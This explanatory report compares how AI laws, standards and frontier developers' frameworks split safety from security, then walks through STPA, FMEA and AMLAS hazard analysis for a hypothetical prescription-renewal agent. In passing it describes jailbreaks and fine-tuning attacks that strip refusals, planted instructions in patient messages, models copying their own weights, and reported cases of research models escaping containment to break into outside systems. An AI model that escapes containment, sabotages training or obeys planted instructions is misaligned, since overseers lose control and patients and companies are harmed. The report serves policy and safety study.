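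Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that legislators postponed the rules partly because the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, now sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Date when the rules apply |
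|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate | 2 August 2028 |

If regulators treat the prescription agent as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the later date would probably apply.

By late October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only harmonised standard available for the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The risk management and cybersecurity standards went out for comment in 2026 and remain drafts. The German consultation on risk management closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

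To save time, CEN and CENELEC have adopted an exceptional rule that lets a draft skip the final vote if it gets a positive result in the consultation, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Developers would get a standard sooner, but its first edition could contain problems that reviewers already pointed out.

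### A British code for security alone

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, covers only security. It treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, and its 13 principles cover the stages from design to the disposal of data and models. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply and "should" for recommendations. It does not apply to systems that academics build only for research and do not plan to deploy.

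The Code gives different duties to "developers", who create or adapt a system, and "system operators", who put it into service. The prescription agent's supplier would be a developer and the clinic a system operator. Both would have to analyse threats, keep an inventory of their assets, and give the agent only the permissions it needs on other systems. If the developer found a threat it could not resolve, it would have to tell the clinic, which would have to tell the agent's users.

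Developers must ensure that every system they release has been security tested, and operators must test again before deployment. The Code recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to the system. It also recommends checking that a model's outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system. This check is relevant to an agent that receives both orders and patients' messages through the same channel.

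A supplier could do all this and still sell an agent with poor medical judgement, because none of the 13 principles requires evidence that a renewal is right for the patient. The requirement closest to the metformin case is that systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". A careful developer might regard a scanned letter as an unexpected input, but one thinking only about attackers could easily miss it.

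Some of the Code's other provisions help with both safety and security. Designers should make human oversight possible, and operators should check their logs for unexpected behaviour, including gradual changes that no attacker caused. A pharmacist who reviews unusual orders may catch both a forged request and an honest mistake. But the Code includes these measures for security, so it does not specify how accurate the pharmacist's review must be or which errors matter most to patients.

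The government wrote the Code partly as the basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a technical specification based on the Code, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both keep the Code's 13 principles and its focus on security. A "European Standard" is not necessarily a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Following EN 304 223 may help a provider prepare for Article 15, but it does not create the legal presumption that the provider complies.

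### Separate ISO and IEC documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards that other bodies often borrow from. NIST, for example, took its definition of a safe system from one of their vocabularies. For AI, ISO and IEC have covered functional safety and security in separate documents.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly. A sensor that stops a machine press when a hand gets too close provides functional safety. The 2024 technical report *Functional safety and AI systems*, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers three ways AI can be involved. Engineers can use AI inside a safety function, as when a camera system recognises the hand. They can also use a conventional safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, or use AI to design a safety function.

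The report also sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can justify its use. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and find methods to achieve them. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. If a large language model alone decided whether a dose was safe, it would be hard to place in Class I, because nobody can review its learned numbers the way an engineer reviews a conventional program. A developer could instead add a conventional safety function around the AI system, such as a simple program that blocks metformin below a certain level of kidney function. This would work only if the program had the latest kidney test result.

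TR 5469 lists resilience to malicious inputs among the factors that affect risk. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that AI work builds on, also has engineers consider a security threat analysis when they can reasonably foresee malicious action. In both documents, an attack matters mainly because it could make a safety function fail. Theft of the model or of patient records is largely outside their scope.

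The corresponding security document is ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on threats to AI systems. It covers attacks such as data poisoning and model theft, whether or not they can injure anyone. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC borrowed some of its definitions for their own security standard. The committee responsible for the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security is also responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, while the committee for AI produced TR 5469.

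Companies cannot be certified against either document, because TR 5469 is a technical report, which only provides information, and 27090 offers guidance. ISO and IEC have been developing a more formal successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440. Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. An annex to that standard lists safety and security among possible objectives. Certification shows that a supplier has a process for setting objectives and managing risks, but the clinic would still have to ask what the supplier had decided about kidney results and forged messages.

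### AI Verify in Singapore

In 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit. Its 11 principles include safety, security and robustness as separate entries. Safety means that AI should not harm people, particularly physically, and security means protecting systems and data from unauthorised access and interference.

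AI Verify differs from NIST's framework in the evidence it collects. The original toolkit runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other principles, including safety and security, a company answers questions about its processes and supplies supporting documents. A complete entry under security may therefore show that the company assessed its risks without showing that anyone tried to break into the system. AI Verify sets no general pass mark, and its organisers do not promise that a tested system is free of risk.

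The original tests were for models that sort or predict from tables and images, so they would be of little use for testing a prescription agent that reads free text. Singapore has since released a separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, and extended the framework's process questions to generative AI. In October 2024, its Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems. Singapore's government, like that of the United States, has both a general list that includes security and more detailed guidance on security alone.

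### One word for both in China

Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security, as Zhao discusses, so translators have to choose an English word each time. In September 2024, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) published a framework whose official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The same Chinese word became "security" in the committee's name and "safety" in the framework's title.

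The framework is guidance, not law. Its first version divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. The inherent risks of models and algorithms include bias, unreliable output and weak robustness, as well as theft, tampering and adversarial attacks. The risks from use include criminal misuse and the spread of knowledge about weapons. A second version, from September 2025, adds a category for wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

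The framework therefore classifies risks first by whether they come from the technology or its use, rather than by whether anyone intended them. The missed kidney result and the planted instructions could both be inherent risks, since each reveals or exploits a limitation of the model. The receptionist's order would be a risk from use. A developer who followed the framework would have less excuse for ignoring attackers than one who followed a pure safety standard. The drawback is that one category contains problems that need different methods.

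Translation can also obscure what a Chinese requirement covers. In 2024 TC260 issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which became the basis of a national standard the next year. Much of it concerns what models learn and write, though an English-speaking engineer might expect it to be about intruders. Its list of risks includes discriminatory content, infringement of other people's rights and political content that the state prohibits. Readers of an English version need to check the individual requirements to see which meaning of "security" applies.

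### The frameworks side by side

The table's last column lists cases that have no clear place, or that a company could overlook if it relied on only one framework.

| Framework | Does it bind? | Under safety | Under security | What falls between or outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No; under revision | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus resilience | Unexpected inputs fit several entries; misuse comes under resilience although the harm may be to people |
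| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Resilience against unauthorised third parties | Robustness shares an article with cybersecurity; misuse by authorised users is unclear |
| UK Code and ETSI EN 304 223 | No | No separate requirement | Protection of AI systems throughout their life | Harmful mistakes by a system that nobody has attacked |
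| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No; informative | Use of AI in and around safety functions | Attacks that could affect safety functions | Theft of models or data that injures nobody |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No; guidance, still a draft in May 2026 | Outside its main subject | Threats specific to AI systems | Accidents without an attacker |
| AI Verify | No | Avoiding harm to people, especially physical harm | Protection from unauthorised access and interference | Process checks may not include an attempted attack |
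| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No | One concept, *anquan*, covers both | The same concept | Accidents and attacks share categories although they need different methods |

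## How do frontier AI rules and companies divide the two?

The clinic's supplier probably pays to use a language model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in its prescription agent, rather than training its own. These companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The rules for frontier models concern disasters much larger than a wrong prescription, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. Most of these rules follow the protection rule, so safety covers the model's behaviour, including misuse, and security covers the model itself.

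### Commitments 5 and 6 of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, gives them one way to do this. Developers may comply with the Act by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered its chapter on safety and security the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

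A developer that follows the chapter must always consider four risks: that the model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it enables large-scale cyberattacks, that it helps someone manipulate whole populations, and that people lose control of it. An outsider tricking the prescription agent into releasing one patient's opioids is not one of these risks. The clinic therefore shouldn't treat a developer's compliance with the Code as evidence that the agent resists forged requests.

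Commitment 5 covers "safety mitigations", such as cleaning the training data, filtering user inputs and model outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users. These measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a finished model a little further, for example on conversations in which it obeys harmful requests, until it stops refusing.

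The Code thus treats resisting jailbreaks as a safety requirement, although the intent rule would make it a security requirement. But developers can't measure jailbreaks as they measure accidents and must use the methods of security testing, because the Code requires testers to be at least as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

Commitment 6 covers "security mitigations", which protect the model and its physical infrastructure against unauthorised release or access, and theft. The developer must first write a Security Goal listing the threat actors it intends to resist. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others the developer expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. This matches Schneider's advice to identify the threats before designing a defence. The Code lists specific security measures, but a developer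 may replace them with others that achieve the same objectives.

The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. A model might copy its own weights to an outside computer or sabotage another model's training, and developers must guard against this with sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can access. The intent rule would class these acts as safety failures, but the Code puts them under security. If the same model broke into a pharmacy's system without copying its own weights, the developer would have to treat the break-in mainly as a loss of control, which calls for safety measures under Commitment 5. The category therefore depends on the model's target, even if the cause is the same.

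The Code lists initially withholding a model's weights as a safety measure, while protecting the withheld weights is a matter of security.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that covers safety and security measures separately. The safety part describes the measures, how they meet the robustness requirement, and their limitations. The security part states the Security Goal, explains how the measures meet it, and justifies any departure from the Code's list. The developer still makes a single decision about whether the overall risk is acceptable. Separate decisions would make little sense, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune away its refusals, which undoes most of the safety work.

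### When anyone can download the model

Commitment 6 applies until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Once the weights are public, nobody needs to steal them. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little from copying an exempt model, because a better one is available for free.

This reasoning works well for theft but less well for tampering. An attacker might poison the training data of an exempt model, and the existence of a stronger open model would not reduce the harm to people who rely on the exempt one. Other cybersecurity rules may cover such an attack, but Commitment 6 no longer does. The word "inferior" can also be hard to apply when one model is better at biology and the other at programming. The exemption also grows over time, because when an open model overtakes an older closed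 one, the closed model's developer no longer has to guard it under the Code.

Commitment 5 has no such end date, but publishing the weights removes most of the tools for meeting it. A developer cannot filter requests on someone else's computer, vet the model's users there or withdraw their access. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but fine-tuning attacks can remove it. The developer's best remaining option is to control what the model learns during training.

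Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data before publishing the weights. The developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. The new one scores 80%, but would have scored 90% if the material had been left in. Removing it prevented 10 of the 60 points of improvement, or a sixth.

The effect could well be this small, because a model that programs well may work out much of how to attack software without having read about attacks. Removal might do more in subjects where a model needs facts it can't deduce, such as the details of laboratory procedures. Anyone who downloaded the model could also try to teach it the missing material. The developer would have made the model somewhat less useful to criminals, but couldn't strengthen the safeguard in copies people already had.

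### What triggers each kind of measure at the companies

The leading developers had written their own frameworks before the Code existed. In each, the company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and decides in advance what to do when a model reaches them. The frameworks differ mainly in whether they require safeguards on the model's behaviour, protection of its weights, or both for a given capability.

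The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had separate "deployment" and "security" standards, both under an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic had said in October 2024 that crossing a threshold could require it to meet the ASL-3 version of either standard. Its planned deployment safeguards were mainly against misuse and included filters and rapid responses to new jailbreaks. Its planned security safeguards included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights. A model that could automate entry-level AI research needed the stronger security but not the stronger deployment filters. This made sense because such a model would be most dangerous if stolen by someone who wanted to speed up their own AI programme, and filters on a chatbot would not stop the thief.

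Separate standards also allowed Anthropic to change one without the other. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to resist. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the revision minor, but removing attackers from the list can lower a security requirement considerably without changing any measure against jailbreaks.

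The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and connects safety and security more closely. Its industry-wide recommendations cover models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Developers of these models should make "a strong argument" covering two routes to disaster, misuse of the product and theft of the weights. For misuse, they should show that users can't reliably jailbreak the model. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, the arguments about both routes should hold against well-funded teams.

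Anthropic suggests that security against such teams would roughly match level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A system at that level can probably withstand most standard operations by the world's most capable state hackers. But Anthropic separates these recommendations from its own plans, and does not promise to follow them regardless of what competitors do. For the new-weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. That plan includes no commitment to reach RAND's level 4, so the security Anthropic has promised could be well below what it thinks the industry needs.

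Safety and security requirements still don't always rise together. At another threshold, for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could secretly sabotage their work, Anthropic recommends monitoring, code review and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, but doesn't separately ask for protection against theft. At the highest threshold, for models that could automate AI research, it recommends every kind of safety and security measure. The developer would have to restrict even its chief executive's access, because a person with full access could remove a model's safeguards without stealing anything.

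The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. When a model reaches "Critical", this duty also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. This is needed because a model can escape or reach people who would misuse it before any customer has used it. For biological and cyber risks, High requires both safeguards against misuse and security controls. For a model's ability to improve AI, High requires only security controls, so a model can need stronger security without needing stronger safeguards against misuse.

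In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could also attack OpenAI's own computers. A single capability can therefore call for both filters that stop customers from misusing the model and barriers that keep the model from escaping the company's computers.

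The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates the two most explicitly. For each "critical capability level", it recommends a RAND security level and sets out a separate process for deciding on deployment safeguards. It recommends level 2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research at competitive cost. For the most serious weapons capabilities, Google therefore recommends weaker protection against theft than Anthropic does, although an exact comparison isn't possible because the two companies define their thresholds differently.

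| Company | What triggers stronger measures | On the model's behaviour | On protection of the model | Can one rise alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A capability, or heavy reliance on the model | Resistance to jailbreaks; evidence against sabotage | Resistance to theft, up to about RAND level 4 in its industry recommendations | Sometimes; weapons thresholds raise both |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability, and the stage a model has reached | Safeguards against misuse and against a misbehaving model | Security controls, also during development at Critical | Yes, for models that can improve AI |
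| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Deployment safeguards, with a review before release | A recommended RAND level for each capability | Yes |

### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

A model may be able to do far more damage once a company's staff start using it in their daily work, even if its capabilities stay the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, therefore uses different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the reviewers assess both the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the document.

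During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm alone. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and restricts the files and tools they can reach. OpenAI calls this layer "security", but its main purpose is to protect other people from the model, while Commitment 6 is mostly about protecting the model from other people. The company tightened this layer after a research model got around its isolation during a cybersecurity test in July. The model broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

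The new arrangements also failed on 20 September, when an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would not have helped much while staff were still deciding whether to give the order, so the automatic stop when monitoring detects an internet connection may be the more important safeguard.

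When OpenAI's staff use a model, it leaves containment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, on monitoring and on classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round safety or security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI installs the same kinds of classifiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Staff could also misuse the model, and the model could send confidential data to the wrong place without being asked.

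A public release brings many more users, some of whom will deliberately seek harmful help. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and adds outside testers for its most capable models. After release, its investigators look for misuse across accounts, including distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of an OpenAI model to copy its abilities. Distillation is a kind of theft, but the thief never accesses the weights and may send only ordinary requests. OpenAI therefore has to monitor how customers use the product to protect against distillation, much as it does to catch people seeking help with weapons.

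The November changes also introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued in September that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for a training run would have to show that the containment works, so a network weakness could be enough to stop the run on safety grounds, even if no outsider had tried to exploit it.

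### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two American states have turned parts of the companies' voluntary practice into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has amended its act, and most of its framework duties now follow California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the differences in deadlines and the New York fines.

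| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Publish how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from its own use of a model | Publish a framework on largely the same subjects |
| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer | Largely the same |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
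| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

Both laws work mainly through disclosure. A developer must publish a framework and follow it, but neither law specifies how well a model must resist jailbreaks or which attackers the company must keep away from the weights. SB 53 also limits its security duty to unreleased weights, for much the same reason that Commitment 6 ends once the weights are published.

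California's definition of a "critical safety incident" combines safety with security. It covers loss of control that injures someone and theft of weights that results in death or injury. If someone quietly copies a model, the developer may therefore have nothing to report under this part of the law until someone gets hurt. Under the EU Code, a developer must report a serious breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, including when someone takes the weights or the model copies them itself. The European rule gives a more useful warning, because nobody can recall a stolen model and the authorities would have some time to prepare before anyone used it.

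OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might evade human oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation, with practices that go beyond the law. The website TensorFeed welcomes such splits because a company can edit a voluntary framework the night before a launch but can't quietly abandon legally required practices. However, SB 53 lets a developer change the legal document if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lower its own standard for jailbreak resistance or weight protection if it did so openly and still met the law's other requirements.

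## What work does the safety requirement call for?

Laws and frameworks leave most of the engineering to the companies that build and run AI systems. The supplier and the clinic have to decide what the prescription agent is for, work out how it could hurt patients, build controls against those harms, and then release it carefully enough to notice what they missed. Utah is trying out two similar real systems. Doctronic's agent renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's issues first prescriptions for acne.

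### Intended use and operating conditions

Safety work starts with a description of the intended use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls for developers to record what the system does, where it will run and who checks its output. In cancer screening, for example, the requirements on the software depend on how closely an independent clinician examines its results.

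The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's agent to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The agent may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and it may renew only drugs on a list of about 190, which contains no controlled substances such as opioids. Patients must prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The agent then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

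If the clinic also excluded controlled substances, its agent could not renew opioids for anyone, including the outsider who plants instructions in a patient's message. Patients with severe pain would have to ask a clinician instead.

The clinic must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the criteria from an existing system, from safety standards or from the views of experts and users. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared Doctronic's agent with existing practice. Pharmacists in most American states can already give certain emergency refills on dispensing history alone. The office also cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, so an agent that refuses too often could also do harm. But it conceded that a pharmacist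 talks to the patient face to face, and that missing test results matter most in long-term illness, which the agent deals with.

### STPA, worked on one renewal

Once the engineers know the intended use, they look for hazards. One influential method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out in full. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find accidents in which every part works. Thomas (2020) divides the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios.

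The agent's engineers first name the losses they want to prevent. These include a patient being harmed by a drug the clinic renewed (L-1) and a patient going without a drug she needs (L-2). The engineers then name the hazards that could lead to these losses. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes an STPA hazard as a state that designers can eliminate or control. A valid order at the pharmacy for a drug that is unsafe for the patient is a hazard (H-1). Her failing kidneys are not a hazard in this sense, because no change to the agent can prevent them.

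Engineers can turn a hazard into a constraint by stating that it must not occur, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does when it applies STPA to frontier AI. For H-1, the constraint is that the pharmacy must never hold a valid renewal order for a drug that is unsafe for the patient. The paper also adds a constraint for when prevention fails. At the clinic, this would require someone to find and cancel an unsafe order before the patient takes the drug.

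The engineers next draw a diagram of who controls what. The clinic's managers set the agent's rules, the agent sends orders, and the pharmacist fills or questions them. Laboratory results, patients' messages and dispensing records return as feedback. Each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the current situation, and a wrong picture can cause an accident. Thomas (2024) uses this idea to explain a crash like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which the legs vibrated as they unfolded and sent a touchdown signal in mid-air, so the computer's process model showed the craft as already on the ground.

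In the third step, engineers consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to renewals.

| How the action is unsafe | Example at the clinic | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | The agent fails to renew a heart drug that is due and safe | L-2 |
| The controller takes it when it is dangerous | The agent renews metformin when the kidney test is out of date | L-1 |
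| The timing or order is wrong | The agent renews while a new blood test is still at the laboratory | L-1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Automatic renewals continue after a clinician has stopped the drug | L-1 |

The last step is to find the circumstances that could produce each unsafe action. Several could lead the agent to renew metformin on an out-of-date test:

- The new result came as a scanned letter, so the table that the agent reads still ends with an older, normal result.
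- Nobody specified how old a result may be, so the agent accepts any normal one.
- The patient had her latest test at a hospital that does not send results to the clinic.
- The supplier trained the agent to avoid gaps in treatment, so it renews even when a result is missing.

An age limit of, say, twelve months would stop the agent from using very old tests. It would not protect a patient whose last readable result is normal and eight months old, while last month's scanned letter reports failing kidneys. The requirement therefore has to cover unread letters as well:

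*The agent must not renew metformin unless the record contains a readable kidney result within the age limit and no unread laboratory document newer than that result. Otherwise it must pass the request to a clinician, who must decide before the patient's tablets run out.*

The clinician's deadline comes from L-2, so anyone who later wants to drop it as inconvenient can see which loss it prevents. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes this link from each requirement to a hazard and a loss. The requirement does not solve the problem of the test at another hospital, because the clinic's record does not mention that test. The agent could ask the patient about recent tests, or the clinic could obtain the hospital's records. A forged laboratory result would be another cause. Security engineers look for such causes through threat modelling,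 and extended versions of STPA also cover them.

Doctronic's pilot has a similar gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is relevant to metformin and that Surescripts does not reliably include it. The office argues that full medical records would improve safety only modestly because the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but metformin is on the list. The office proposed requiring current laboratory values before the agent releases certain drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone, but no such condition for metformin.

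Doctronic's agent asks patients about their recent health and laboratory tests. These questions would help a patient who knows her kidneys have worsened, but not one who never heard about the test result. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or see a clinician by video, while letting them decline both.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences for the whole. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for how often it occurs (O) and for how hard it is to detect (D), then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first:

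Priority = S × O × D

Suppose the clinic's connection to the laboratory sometimes goes down, and staff notice quickly. The engineers might give this failure scores of 6, 4 and 2, for a priority of 48. A fault that files a result under the wrong patient is more serious, rarer and much harder to spot. Its scores of 9, 2 and 8 give it a priority of 144, so the engineers would deal with it first.

An analyst using this method could easily miss the metformin case because each part worked: the laboratory sent its letter, the scanner stored it, the table showed every numerical result it had received, and the agent read the table correctly. With some imagination she could still list "agent lacks the latest result" as a failure, but looking for broken parts would not naturally lead her to it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) likewise assigns broken components to FMEA, and unsafe interactions and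 inadequate control to STPA.

FMEA remains useful for parts that break, such as servers, scanners and network connections. STPA takes a lot of labour, and its results depend on the control diagram. If the engineers leave the outside hospital off the diagram, they will probably overlook its missing test results.

Researchers now use language models to draft unsafe actions and loss scenarios, so STPA takes less effort. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found new hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. An engineer who relies on the tool therefore also has to check its output.

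### What changes when the component is learned

An engineer can check a conventional rule that blocks metformin below a certain kidney function score by reading it and testing scores on either side of the limit. But nobody can completely specify how a model should understand every message a patient might send. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers largely replace detailed specifications with representative data.

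In supervised learning, the developer collects *n* examples, each an input *x* paired with the correct output *y*:

T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

Training searches for a function *h* that approximates the unknown function *f* connecting inputs to correct outputs. It reduces the difference between *h*'s outputs and the correct ones on a set of examples. This doesn't guarantee that *h* will be accurate on other inputs, and no set of examples can include every possible input. A single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, so a car's camera will keep producing images that no developer has collected.

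Engineers must therefore check the data as well. If every example came from a clinic that received its results as numbers, the model had no chance to learn about scanned letters. The inputs can also change after release. If a laboratory switches its creatinine reports from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a normal value of 1 becomes about 88. A simple program that checks units and plausible ranges could catch this change, whereas a model might produce a fluent but wrong interpretation.

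### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, AMLAS, adds safety work to each stage of building a learned component. Suppose the agent's supplier decides to fix the metformin problem by training a separate model to find kidney results in scanned letters. The supplier could take this letter reader through the six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The engineers take the requirement about unread laboratory documents from the hazard analysis and decide how much of it the letter reader must meet. They also consider the other checks, such as a pharmacist's review.
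2. **Safety requirements.** They turn the reader's share into something measurable, such as missing no more than one in 1,000 letters that contain a kidney result.
3. **Data management.** They specify the letters they need, including poor scans and letters from every laboratory that writes to the clinic, then collect and check them.
4. **Model learning.** They choose a type of model, train it and test it during development.
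5. **Verification.** They test the finished model against the requirements on letters that it did not see in training.
6. **Deployment.** They connect the reader to the agent and test whether the whole system still meets its safety requirements.

At the second stage, engineers must translate a medical or physical need into a property of a model's output. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres before a crossing. For the model, this means that the boxes it draws around people in an image may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits the whole person.

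The engineers must also justify the number in the requirement. If the clinic receives 2,000 letters with kidney results a year, a reader that misses one in 1,000 will miss about two. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those patients take metformin and whether someone else would notice the missed results. If verification shows that the reader misses handwritten letters, the engineers return to the third stage and collect more of them, or change the requirement so that a clinician reads all handwriting.

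Engineers have since tried AMLAS on different components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and describes a process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists applications to satellite wildfire detection and a system that advises on sepsis treatment. The centre also provides a prototype software tool that helps engineers assemble the safety case. These applications are mainly worked examples, so they show that engineers can complete the process but give little evidence on whether it reduces accidents.

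*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and reward. In its example of a delivery vehicle, the reward that engineers choose at the fourth stage influences which situations the vehicle explores, and so changes the data they were supposed to have settled at the third stage. The paper identifies this as an unsolved problem.

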